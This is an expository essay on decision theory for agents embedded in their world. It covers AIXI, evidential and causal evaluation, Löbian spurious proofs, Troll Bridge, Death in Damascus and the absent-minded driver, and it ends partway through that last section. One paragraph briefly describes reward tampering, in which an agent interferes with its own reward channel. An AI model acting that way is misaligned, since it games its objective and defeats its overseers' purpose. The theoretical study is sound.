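# Evaluating policies by their consequences when the agent is part of the world

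## What evaluating a policy by its consequences requires

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent scores every possible outcome by how good it is, multiplies each score by the probability of that outcome given the option, and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

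Theorists developed this procedure for an agent outside the situation it is judging, roughly as a chess player is outside the board. A person or a robot, however, is a physical object inside the world it is trying to predict, and its own deliberation is one of the processes in that world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such an agent embedded and survey the ways the standard procedure fails for it.

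When choices stretch over time, the thing to evaluate is a policy: a rule that assigns an action to every history the agent might have seen, where a history is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid \pi)\,u(o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o\mid\pi)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given the policy $\pi$, and $u(o)$ is the utility of $o$, a number for how good that outcome is.

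Evaluating a policy with this sum requires a set of options for $\pi$ to range over. It also requires a model that maps options to outcomes, including the options the agent will reject, because rejecting an option for a reason requires a view of what it would have led to. The model's prediction of what would happen if the agent chose a given option is a counterfactual. The third requirement is a domain of value, the kind of thing that $u$ scores, such as sums of money, sensory inputs or whole histories of the universe. Finally, the model must give the process that generates the outcomes a nonzero starting probability, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Learning theorists call this condition realizability, and game theorists call it a grain of truth.

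### Savage's acts, states and consequences

The statistician Leonard Savage supplied the best-known framework for all this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets it out with a walk in doubtful weather. States of the world are the features the agent has no control over and is uncertain about: rain or no rain. Consequences are what the agent cares about, such as a miserable wet stroll. An act is a function from states to consequences. Leaving the umbrella at home is the function that sends "rain" to a miserable wet stroll and "no rain" to a very comfortable one; taking it sends both to a merely comfortable one. The value of an act $f$ is then

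$$U(f)=\sum_{s} P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.4 and the utilities are 10 for very comfortable, 8 for comfortable and 0 for miserable. Going without the umbrella then has an expected utility of 6, and taking it has an expected utility of 8.

In Savage's theory, the agent's options are acts, and each act maps states to consequences. The agent has beliefs only about states and desires only about consequences, which keeps the theory tidy. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes a state as a description sufficient to compute the consequence of every act. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* shows that with $a$ acts and $c$ consequences, there are at most $c^a$ states worth distinguishing. A smoker who may continue or quit, and who may or may not get cancer, faces four: she gets cancer whatever she does, in neither case, only if she continues, or only if she quits.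 Each state therefore already contains the answer to every counterfactual the agent could raise. Whoever draws up the decision table has to supply these answers, because Savage's theory does not derive them.

The states in the table must also be independent of the acts. One of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, holds that a preference between two acts should not depend on the states in which both have the same consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is reasonable only if choosing an act does not change the probabilities of the states. A smoker who sorts the states by how long she will live violates this condition, since smoking shortens life. She must instead sort them by how her body is disposed to react to smoke. Perhaps such a re-sorting always exists, but finding it requires already knowing which features of the world are independent of the choice.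 This is easy to know for rain, but it is disputed when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction.

### AIXI, the outside agent in full

Savage's table covers only a single choice and leaves open where the probabilities come from. AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, fills both gaps. No computer can run it, but it is useful as a precise definition of ideal behaviour for an agent outside its environment.

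At each step $t$ the agent emits an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$ consisting of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, which is a number. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes the environment as a machine that receives the actions on a one-way input tape and writes observations and rewards on a one-way output tape. Nothing else passes between the two. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the value of a policy in such an environment as follows (with $h$ here for a history):

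$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{h_{1:t}}\gamma_t\,r_t\,\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t})$$

The environment $\nu$ is a function that gives the probability of each sequence of percepts for each sequence of actions. A history of length $t$ is written $h_{1:t}$, and $\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t})$ is the probability that this history occurs when policy $\pi$ supplies the actions. The reward in the history's last percept is $r_t$. The discount $\gamma_t$ is the weight on rewards at time $t$, and the weights have a finite sum so that the weighted total of rewards is also finite. The inner sum is over all histories of a given length, and the outer sum is over all lengths.

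AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it replaces $\nu$ with a weighted mixture $\xi$ of all the environments in a very large class. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses a starting weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$ for each environment, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. As percepts come in, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the environments that predicted them. AIXI is the policy with the highest value under $\xi$. The class contains every computable environment, so realizability holds if the real environment is computable.

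AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities of the possible next percepts may sum to less than one. AIXI uses them because some programs stop producing output, and the halting problem (no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will finish) means nobody can exclude all such programs beforehand. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall from one as the agent's probability of dying, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent maximising value behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a permanent state with reward zero.

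Because of that zero, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy ranks highest. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 pays a reward of 1 and is safe, while action 2 pays 2 but ends the interaction with probability one half each time. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If 3 is subtracted from every reward, the safe policy drops to −2 but the risky one only to −1/3, because death ends the losses. Under an ordinary probability distribution, every policy would lose the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that if all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will take an action that means certain death whenever one is available.

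Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the shortfall has much to do with the agent dying. On their alternative reading, it represents ignorance, because the hypothesis has stopped making predictions. On either reading, the value of a policy depends on a convention for valuing histories that break off, even if the agent is outside its world. They also show how to replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the history. AIXI then no longer needs rewards, but it still values only what passes through its own input and output channels.

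### The same agent inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. This picture is called Cartesian, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter, and AIXI fits it. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

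A short program from Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, written here with its two calls to the agent on separate lines, illustrates the difference using Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to also take a transparent box holding a thousand dollars. The agent returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both.

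```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return opaque + (1000 if choice == 2 else 0)
```

The first call represents the predictor running the agent's program, and the second represents the agent choosing. A world program like this computes a whole world, with the agent's program inside it.

When the agent is part of the world, the first requirement to fail is a set of options. `world()` has no parameter. Nesov (2010) points out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that replacing both calls to `agent()` with the agent's code leaves a constant program with nothing to vary. If `agent()` in fact returns 1, then "`agent()` returns 2" is a contradiction rather than an untried input.

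The map from options to outcomes also fails. If the agent treats only the second call as its own and holds the prediction fixed, returning 2 looks better by 1,000 dollars in every case, and the best conceivable result is 1,001,000 dollars. No agent can get that result, because both calls run the same deterministic program and return the same number. The only possible results are 1,000,000 and 1,000 dollars. Searching the code for calls to `agent()` does not always reveal the dependence between the prediction and the agent's choice. In a variant by Nesov, the predictor runs a different program that provably gives the same output, so the agent has to work out the dependence by reasoning.

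The domain of value also changes. `world()` returns a number that depends on what is in the boxes, whether or not the agent receives any signal about it. A reward signal was a good stand-in for this value while the agent could not reach the channel that delivered it. When the channel is part of the world, an agent that values the signal may do best by interfering with the channel, which is called reward tampering.

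Realizability fails for AIXI because its hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI itself is harder to compute than these environments, so a history that includes AIXI's own actions comes from a process outside its hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the first has no true hypothesis about that environment, and theorems that assume one do not apply.

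The lack of realizability harms prediction less than it might seem. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's starting weight, whether or not any hypothesis is true. But evaluating policies requires more than good prediction. Without realizability, the weights can oscillate forever, the agent may misidentify what causes what, and the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions do not apply, because they all assume realizability.

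### Two readings of "given the policy"

The bar in $P(o\mid\pi)$ has two main readings. The difference hardly matters for an agent outside the world, but for an agent inside it, the two readings can lead to opposite choices.

An agent evaluates an option evidentially by conditioning on it. The agent treats its choice as news and asks how good the world is likely to be if the news is true. This changes its expectations about everything correlated with the choice, including things already settled.

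An agent evaluates an option causally by intervening on it. It imagines that the choice is fixed from outside, independently of whatever normally produces it, and works out what would follow. Its beliefs about anything the choice does not cause stay the same.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both for an action $a$, a percept $e$ and a hidden state $s$ that may influence them both:

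$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)\qquad P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The evidential formula is on the left and the causal one is on the right. They differ only in the last factor. In Newcomb's problem, $s$ is the content of the opaque box. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, evidential evaluation values taking one box at 990,000 dollars and taking both at 11,000. Causal evaluation uses the same probability of a full box for both actions, so taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever that probability is. Philosophers have not settled which choice is right. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

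Everitt and colleagues also give a case where conditioning on an action seems to lead to a bad choice. A parasite makes people fond of cats and causes unpleasant symptoms. Petting a kitten is enjoyable and does not cause infection, but it is evidence of being infected, so the evidential agent does not pet the kitten. Savage's formula allows either the evidential or the causal reading. For policies, the evidential reading has two versions, because the agent may condition on its next action or on its whole future policy. Everitt and colleagues find only one natural way to extend the causal reading to policies.

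### Four tests of coherence

Call a way of evaluating policies coherent if it passes four tests.

1. Every policy gets a definite value, including the policies the agent will not follow.
2. The beliefs used in choosing stay correct once the choice is made. An agent that walks up to `world()` sure of a full box, and takes both boxes on the strength of it, has made its own belief false.
3. The agent's values can be stated without a designated input channel. Any rule that translates physical states into the terms of those values (a bridge rule) then becomes part of what needs justifying.
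4. The agent can learn from experience, so that a wrong model of its options' consequences does not stay wrong for good.

In its intended setting, AIXI fails the third test by construction but does well on three others. Its policies have definite values given the convention about broken-off histories, its choices cannot falsify its beliefs about how the environment responds to actions, and it learns.

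For an embedded agent, meeting one test can mean failing another. Conditioning on an action requires that the action have positive probability; if the agent is certain it will not take the action, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the model to give every action some probability, which ensures a definite value. But they also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, so, as they acknowledge, the model does not match reality. A definite value can also be unreasonable. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that reasons about its own program can end up preferring a five-dollar bill to a ten.

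## When the agent's own choice is among the things it predicts

A model of the whole world includes the agent, so it also predicts what the agent will do. In evidential evaluation, this prediction enters the calculation directly. The value of an action $a$ is

$$E[u\mid a]=\frac{\sum_{o}P(o,a)\,u(o)}{P(a)}$$

where $P(o,a)$ is the probability that the agent takes $a$ and outcome $o$ follows, and $P(a)$ is the agent's probability of taking $a$ at all. Standard probability theory gives probability one to every logical truth. An agent that follows it and knows its own source code is therefore certain of its action before it has evaluated anything, which leaves the value of every other action undefined.

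If the agent is slightly uncertain about its own choice, the formula is defined, but its answer can still be unreasonable. Suppose a robot can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten. It thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will take the ten, and nine-tenths of that chance comes from a hardware fault that would also do 100 dollars of damage. Given that it takes the ten, the robot expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (10 − 100) = −80 dollars, so it takes the five. Deleting the fault from the model changes no probability by more than one in a million before conditioning, but it raises the expected value of taking the ten from −80 to 10 dollars. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar agent that always turns left, because it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

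Such a belief can also persist because the robot never takes the ten, and so never sees what happens when a healthy robot takes it. Agents outside their environment can also leave a good option untried, but here the robot's reluctance helps make the option look bad, because the less often a healthy robot would take the ten, the larger the share of ten-taking cases that involve a fault.

### Why an agent that searches for proofs takes the five

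An agent might avoid these small probabilities by proving what each option leads to. In the five-and-ten problem, the world program simply returns whatever the agent returns, and the agent has the source code of both. Demski and Garrabrant give it roughly this procedure:

```
def agent():
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
      "if agent() = 5 then world() = x, and
       if agent() = 10 then world() = y"      (x, y from 0, 5, 10)
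    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

This looks safe, since taking the five pays 5 and taking the ten pays 10. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about programs and about proofs. Write $\Box P$ for "the system proves $P$". Löb's theorem is then:

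$$\text{if the system proves } \Box P\to P,\ \text{then the system proves } P.$$

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove $\Box P\to P$, which means "if the system proves $P$, then $P$ is true", only for sentences $P$ that it already proves. So even a trustworthy system cannot prove this for every sentence. When $P$ is "0 = 1", $\Box P\to P$ means that the system is consistent, so a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

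The argument in the five-and-ten problem uses the following sentence, $P$: "if the agent returns 5, the world returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the world returns 0".

1. Suppose the system proves $P$.
2. The agent's search then turns up a proof with $x>y$, because 5 is greater than 0, and the agent returns 5.
3. The world returns 5 as well, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In ordinary logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true, so the second half of $P$ is true.
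5. Hence, if the system proves $P$, then $P$ is true. The system can follow steps 1 to 4 by reading the two programs, so it proves $\Box P\to P$.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and $P$ is true, but only because the agent takes the five. The agent cannot correct the error by thinking further, because it has no false belief to find. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while a real agent stops searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited resources.

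The procedure above requires a proof only for taking the five. An agent that looks for a payoff for each bill separately and takes the better one can fail in the same way. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) traces the failure to the agent's knowledge of the order in which it searches. Suppose that for each bill the agent checks possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. For the five it checks 5 first, and for the ten it checks 0 first. If the system proved that the agent does not take the ten, it would also prove "if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 0", because the condition would be false. The agent would record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and take the five. A proof that the agent does not take the ten would therefore make that statement true, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof again exists. The agent must know that it checks 0 first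 to complete this argument.

### Three repairs and what they cost

One repair keeps the agent from knowing what it will do. The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. Nesov proposed this rule, which Slepnev (2011) calls "playing chicken with the universe" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. If the system proves only truths, it can never prove that the agent will not take an action, because the agent would then take that action and make the theorem false.

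Slepnev applies the rule to Newcomb's problem. From the world program alone, the system proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000. Suppose it also proved that taking one box yields $42. The two payoffs for one box contradict each other, so the system would prove that the agent does not take one box. Under the rule, the agent would then immediately take one box, which would make that proof's conclusion false. A sound system therefore proves only the two correct payoffs, and the agent takes one box.

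With this rule, Slepnev's agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops, so no computer can run it. If the system proves no payoff for some action, the agent also has no value to compare for that action. Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule from its source code if it could.

Another repair is to choose the search order carefully. Suppose that for each action the agent first looks for a proof that the payoff is some unbeatably high number. If the system proved that the agent does not take the ten, it would also prove that taking the ten pays this enormous amount, because an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent would then choose the ten. This search order has the same effect as the chicken rule, without an explicit check. For agents that know their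 search order, Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best available action in every world they might face. Checking short proofs first is less reliable. It gives the right answer in the simple five-and-ten problem, but if the world program is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may be spurious.

The remaining fix is for the agent to explore by taking each action with some small probability $\varepsilon$, so that in repeated situations it gathers evidence about all of them. This works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

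Even then, exploration measures the wrong quantity when other people predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. An applicant with a policy of stealing won't get the job, but a theft that comes from a rare random impulse may go unpredicted and unpunished. An agent that explores by stealing at random therefore mistakes the payoff of a random theft for the payoff of a policy of stealing.

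### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case in which the chicken rule itself causes the trouble. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying off it. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the purely logical version, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in the agent's formal system. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields at least as much as the alternative. Suppose it has also proved that crossing yields −10. If it crosses anyway, it has proved two different utilities for crossing, so its system is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore make it true that crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing yields −10, so it doesn't cross.

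Demski does not object to that decision. The bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, and the agent cannot prove that it is. An agent that uses probabilities should do better, because it can accept a small risk. Demski's version follows this procedure:

- If the probability of crossing is zero, cross.
- If the probability of not crossing is zero, do not cross.
- Otherwise take the action with the higher expected utility, and do not cross if they are equal.

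The agent gives probability one to whatever its system proves. The troll now blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of the first line. Suppose the system proves that crossing has utility −10, and suppose the agent crosses. It can't have crossed to maximize expected utility, because it is certain that crossing has utility −10 and not crossing has utility 0. It must have crossed because of the first line, so the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10. Löb's theorem applies as before.

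The agent ends up certain that there will be an explosion if it crosses. If it gave the explosion a chance of one in a million, crossing would be worth almost 10. Demski notes that the agent still refuses to cross even when the explosion is nearly harmless, with a payoff of −0.000001 instead of −10.

The chicken rule makes the agent vulnerable to this failure. It prevents the system from ruling out any action, so that the agent can compare them all. But an action the agent does not take then remains possible only in scenarios where the system has proved something false, and the troll penalizes the agent in those scenarios.

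Random exploration fails similarly in a repeated version of the problem where the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an agent using it may cross safely for a long time, then find the Löbian proof one day and never cross again. If an agent learns by trial and error without reasoning about proofs, the troll can stop it from learning that the bridge is safe, but the agent still crosses if it starts out optimistic.

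A reader of the post argued that the agent's reasoning sounds sane in plain words: if I cross, I must have proved my own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so I had better not cross. This is a fair defence of the purely logical agent, but not of the probabilistic one, which doesn't need to prove that crossing is safe. Demski compares the probabilistic agent to a chess player who should first work out where a move leads, but instead rejects it because only a bad player would make it and a bad player would then lose the game.

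Giving up the chicken rule would bring back ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Demski leaves open whether agents need a new account of logical counterfactuals or must accept being vulnerable in cases like this.

### Death in Damascus

Causal evaluation avoids dividing by the probability of an action, but the values it assigns can still depend on that probability, because what the agent expects to do affects its beliefs about the world. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) illustrates this with a story. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book that lists a place for each person, based on a very reliable prediction of where that person will be.

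Say that survival is worth 1 and death 0, and that the book is right 99% of the time wherever the man goes. Let $q$ be his probability of going to Aleppo. The chance that Death is waiting there is $0.99q+0.01(1-q)$. Since the man's choice does not cause what is already in the book, the causal values are

$$V(\text{Aleppo})=0.99-0.98q\qquad V(\text{Damascus})=0.01+0.98q$$

If he is sure he will flee, staying is worth 0.99 and fleeing 0.01. If he therefore becomes sure he will stay, the values swap. Whichever city he settles on, he then has reason to prefer the other, so a firm decision doesn't meet the requirement that the beliefs used in choosing stay correct afterwards. Evidential evaluation is steadier here because it values both cities at 0.01 for every $q$ strictly between zero and one.

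Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for this kind of instability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). An option is ratifiable if no other option would look better to an agent that had finally decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable, because an agent that has decided to do so expects the opaque box to be empty, and taking both is still worth 1,000 dollars more than taking one. Taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent that has decided on it expects the box to be full and would gain 1,000 dollars by taking the other as well. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable.

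Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) treats deliberation as a process that can settle. The agent raises the probability of acts that currently look better than average, revises its beliefs about the world to match, evaluates the acts again, and repeats. The process settles where no revision would improve matters. In the symmetric story, this happens at $q=0.5$, where both cities are worth 0.5. If making the journey subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, it happens at about $q=0.45$, where both are worth 0.45.

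An equilibrium gives every option a definite value and makes the agent's beliefs consistent with each other, but it does not determine which city he should choose. James Joyce, in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), holds that the agent may then pick either option. But if he sets off for Aleppo, he learns that he is heading there, $q$ rises towards one, and Damascus looks better again. A coin that Death cannot predict would help. In the version without travel costs, tossing it gives him an even chance of survival, and if he has decided to toss it, neither city looks better. However, the coin is a new option, and a deterministic agent whose predictor has its source code may have no such coin.

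### Can a deliberating agent predict its own act?

All of this assumes that an agent can have a probability for an act while deciding whether to perform it. Wolfgang Spohn denied this in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), arguing that an adequate decision model contains no probabilities for the acts under consideration. Isaac Levi defended a similar view, which he summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

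Spohn and Levi's case against assigning probabilities to one's own options rests partly on betting. On a common account, a person who believes something to degree 0.3 regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true. But if someone choosing between tea and coffee is offered such a ticket on "I will have tea", she can buy it, drink tea and come out ahead, unless she prefers coffee by 70 cents or more. Her willingness to buy depends on what she stands to gain, so it doesn't show how likely she thought she was to have tea. Spohn and Levi also argue that such probabilities would be useless, since a chooser needs to know how good each act is, and knowing how likely she is to perform it doesn't help her choose.

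Levi also argues that if an agent is certain that she will choose rationally and knows which options are best, she is certain that she will not take any inferior option. If options she is certain not to take are not open to her, only the best ones remain, and the principle that she should choose a best option rules nothing out.

Joyce replied in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002) that the betting argument shows a fault in using bets to measure belief. Water has a temperature even if the thermometer used to measure it warms it. Joyce also holds that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, and that deciding deliberately requires them, though they play no part in justifying the act. Włodek Rabinowicz concluded in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that neither the betting argument nor the argument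 that self-predictions are useless rules out self-prediction. Alan Hájek answered a wider range of arguments in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and defended act probabilities as rational.

The replies to the betting argument seem right, and the case against Spohn and Levi is even stronger for an embedded agent. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is infallible, the opaque box is full exactly when the agent takes one box, so the probability that the box is full is also the probability that the agent takes one box. An agent that refuses to assign a probability to its own choice must therefore refuse to assign one to the box's contents. AIXI can easily follow Spohn's rule, because its environments take actions as inputs and assign them no probabilities. An agent inside the world could follow it only by leaving everything that reveals its choice out of its model.

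Levi's worry about certainty is harder to dismiss. The five-and-ten problem is a precise example of an agent that cannot compare an option with others because it knows it will not take that option. But this is an objection only to certainty about one's own acts, not to assigning them intermediate probabilities.

### Valuing a policy over time

When the agent acts repeatedly, it must also decide how much of its future behaviour to treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues extend their model $\mu$, in which every action has positive probability, to an agent with a fixed finite lifetime. For a history $h$, a next action $a$ and a percept $e$, all three of their value functions have the form

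$$V^{\pi}(ha)=\sum_{e}p(e)\,\bigl(u(e)+V^{\pi}(hae)\bigr)$$

Here $u(e)$ is the utility of the percept, and $V^{\pi}(hae)$ is the value of continuing with policy $\pi$ after it. Values beyond the end of the agent's lifetime are zero. The value functions differ only in the probability $p(e)$:

- The action-evidential value uses $\mu(e\mid h,a)$, which conditions on the next action.
- The policy-evidential value uses $\mu(e\mid h,a,\pi_{\text{later}})$, which also conditions on everything the policy would do afterwards, including in situations that may never arise.
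- The causal value uses $\mu(e\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))$, which intervenes on the next action.

The causal value is the same whether the agent intervenes on its next action or on its whole future policy, because an intervention gives no evidence about its causes and later actions cannot affect earlier percepts.

The two evidential values lead to different choices in a sequential version of the parasite problem. Before it might meet a kitten, the agent can visit a doctor who tests for the parasite and removes it. The visit has a utility of −4, an untreated infection −10, and petting a kitten +1. The chance of infection starts at one half. For an agent that would not pet the kitten, the visit is worthwhile if the chance of infection is above 0.4. The policy-evidential agent reasons that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The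 action-evidential agent does not count that evidence before it meets a kitten, so it goes to the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues require a policy-evidential agent's plans to be time consistent, which means that the agent must still want to carry out its plan when the moment comes. This excludes most plans that might seem to make rain less likely by having the agent do something improbable whenever it rains. Once it is raining, the improbable action is usually not the best one.

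They also try the value functions on two extensions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can pay 300,000 dollars, before the prediction, for a contract that fines it 2,000 dollars if it takes both boxes. In the other, it may look into the opaque box before choosing. The agents decide as follows:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
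| Newcomb with contract | no contract, one box | no contract, one box | contract, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | does not look, one box | does not look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Parasite | does not pet | does not pet | pets |
| Parasite with doctor | doctor, does not pet | no doctor, does not pet | doctor, pets |

The causal agent with the contract pays 300,000 dollars to change its own later choice, and usually ends up with 700,000 dollars, while the evidential agents get a million. Oddly, the evidential agents turn down free information, because they would take both boxes once they saw the contents. Everitt and colleagues judge an evaluation by how much utility it earns. Causal evaluation earns less in the Newcomb problems and evidential evaluation earns less in the parasite problems, so they accept neither as the final answer.

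Another weakness of causal evaluation is that an agent's choices can depend on how the modeller divides uncertainty between the hidden state, such as an infection, and the randomness of the environment. A modeller can often move uncertainty from the hidden state into the environment's randomness without changing the probability of any action or percept. This leaves the evidential values the same but may change the causal value. If the model has just one hidden state, the causal value always equals the action-evidential value. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for dividing the uncertainty.

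### Joint AIXI

Everitt and colleagues take the model $\mu$ as given. Wyeth and Hutter ask what happens when an agent has to learn it while treating its own actions as part of what the model explains. Their agent, Joint AIXI, regards the whole history of actions and percepts as a single sequence. Its belief $\xi_U$ is a weighted mixture of all semimeasures $\nu_i$ over such sequences that an algorithm can approximate from below, with starting weights $w_i$. To predict a percept, it conditions on the history and on its next action:

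$$\xi_U(e\mid ha)=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha)\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

Unlike AIXI, Joint AIXI weights hypotheses by how well they predicted its actions as well as its percepts. If two hypotheses have equal weight, and one gives the agent's next action a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1, then after that action the first has nine times the weight of the second, even if both have predicted every percept equally well. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a kind of sequential action-evidential evaluation.

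If the agent instead starts with independent beliefs about its policy and its environment, its actions give it no evidence about the environment. It then predicts using the same kind of mixture that AIXI uses.

An agent that learns from its own actions can predict badly even in a very simple environment. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and each percept is a reward equal to the latest action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, Joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the action. The probability it assigns to all the percepts matching shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. AIXI's probability for the same percepts stays above a fixed positive number, because this environment is one of its hypotheses and never loses weight.

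The result changes if Joint AIXI first normalises its beliefs. Under a semimeasure, the probabilities of the possible next symbols can sum to less than one, and normalisation divides them by their sum so that they total one. Wyeth and Hutter show that the agent's predictions then converge to the truth in every deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions it takes, as long as the percepts never stop. They suspect that this does not extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

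Together, the two theorems show that Joint AIXI fails to become confident in the echo environment because it keeps assigning probability to receiving no percept at all. After normalisation, the probability of the correct percept goes to one, so even before normalisation the wrong percept must become negligible compared with the right one. The probability assigned to no percept can be interpreted in two ways: either the agent continues to expect to die, or it continues to rely on hypotheses that have stopped making predictions.

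The failure has also been shown only when an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary because Joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than its own hypotheses, which leaves them without useful guarantees about its actions. Reflective oracles remove this reason by letting the hypotheses include agents like Joint AIXI. The damaging sequences are all uncomputable, and Joint AIXI's own policy may never produce one. It is not known whether Joint AIXI learns to act well when it chooses its own actions.

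## Choosing a policy when the same computation runs in several places

An agent may face the same choice more than once without being able to tell. It may have forgotten that it has already acted, a copy of its program may be running in the next room, or a predictor may have run the program yesterday. Changing the policy changes the outcome of all these runs, but an agent that evaluates a single act considers only the run it is in. Evaluating policies and evaluating single acts can therefore lead to different choices, even if the agent knows exactly how its world works.

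### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. Taking the first highway exit leads him to a disastrous area (utility 0), taking the second gets him home (utility 4), and driving past both means a night in a motel (utility 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another, so his plan must be the same for both.

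If he cannot randomise, he can plan only to exit, which pays 0, or to continue, which pays 1. He does better by randomising afresh at each junction. If he continues with probability $p$, his average payoff is

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

This is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals $4/3$.

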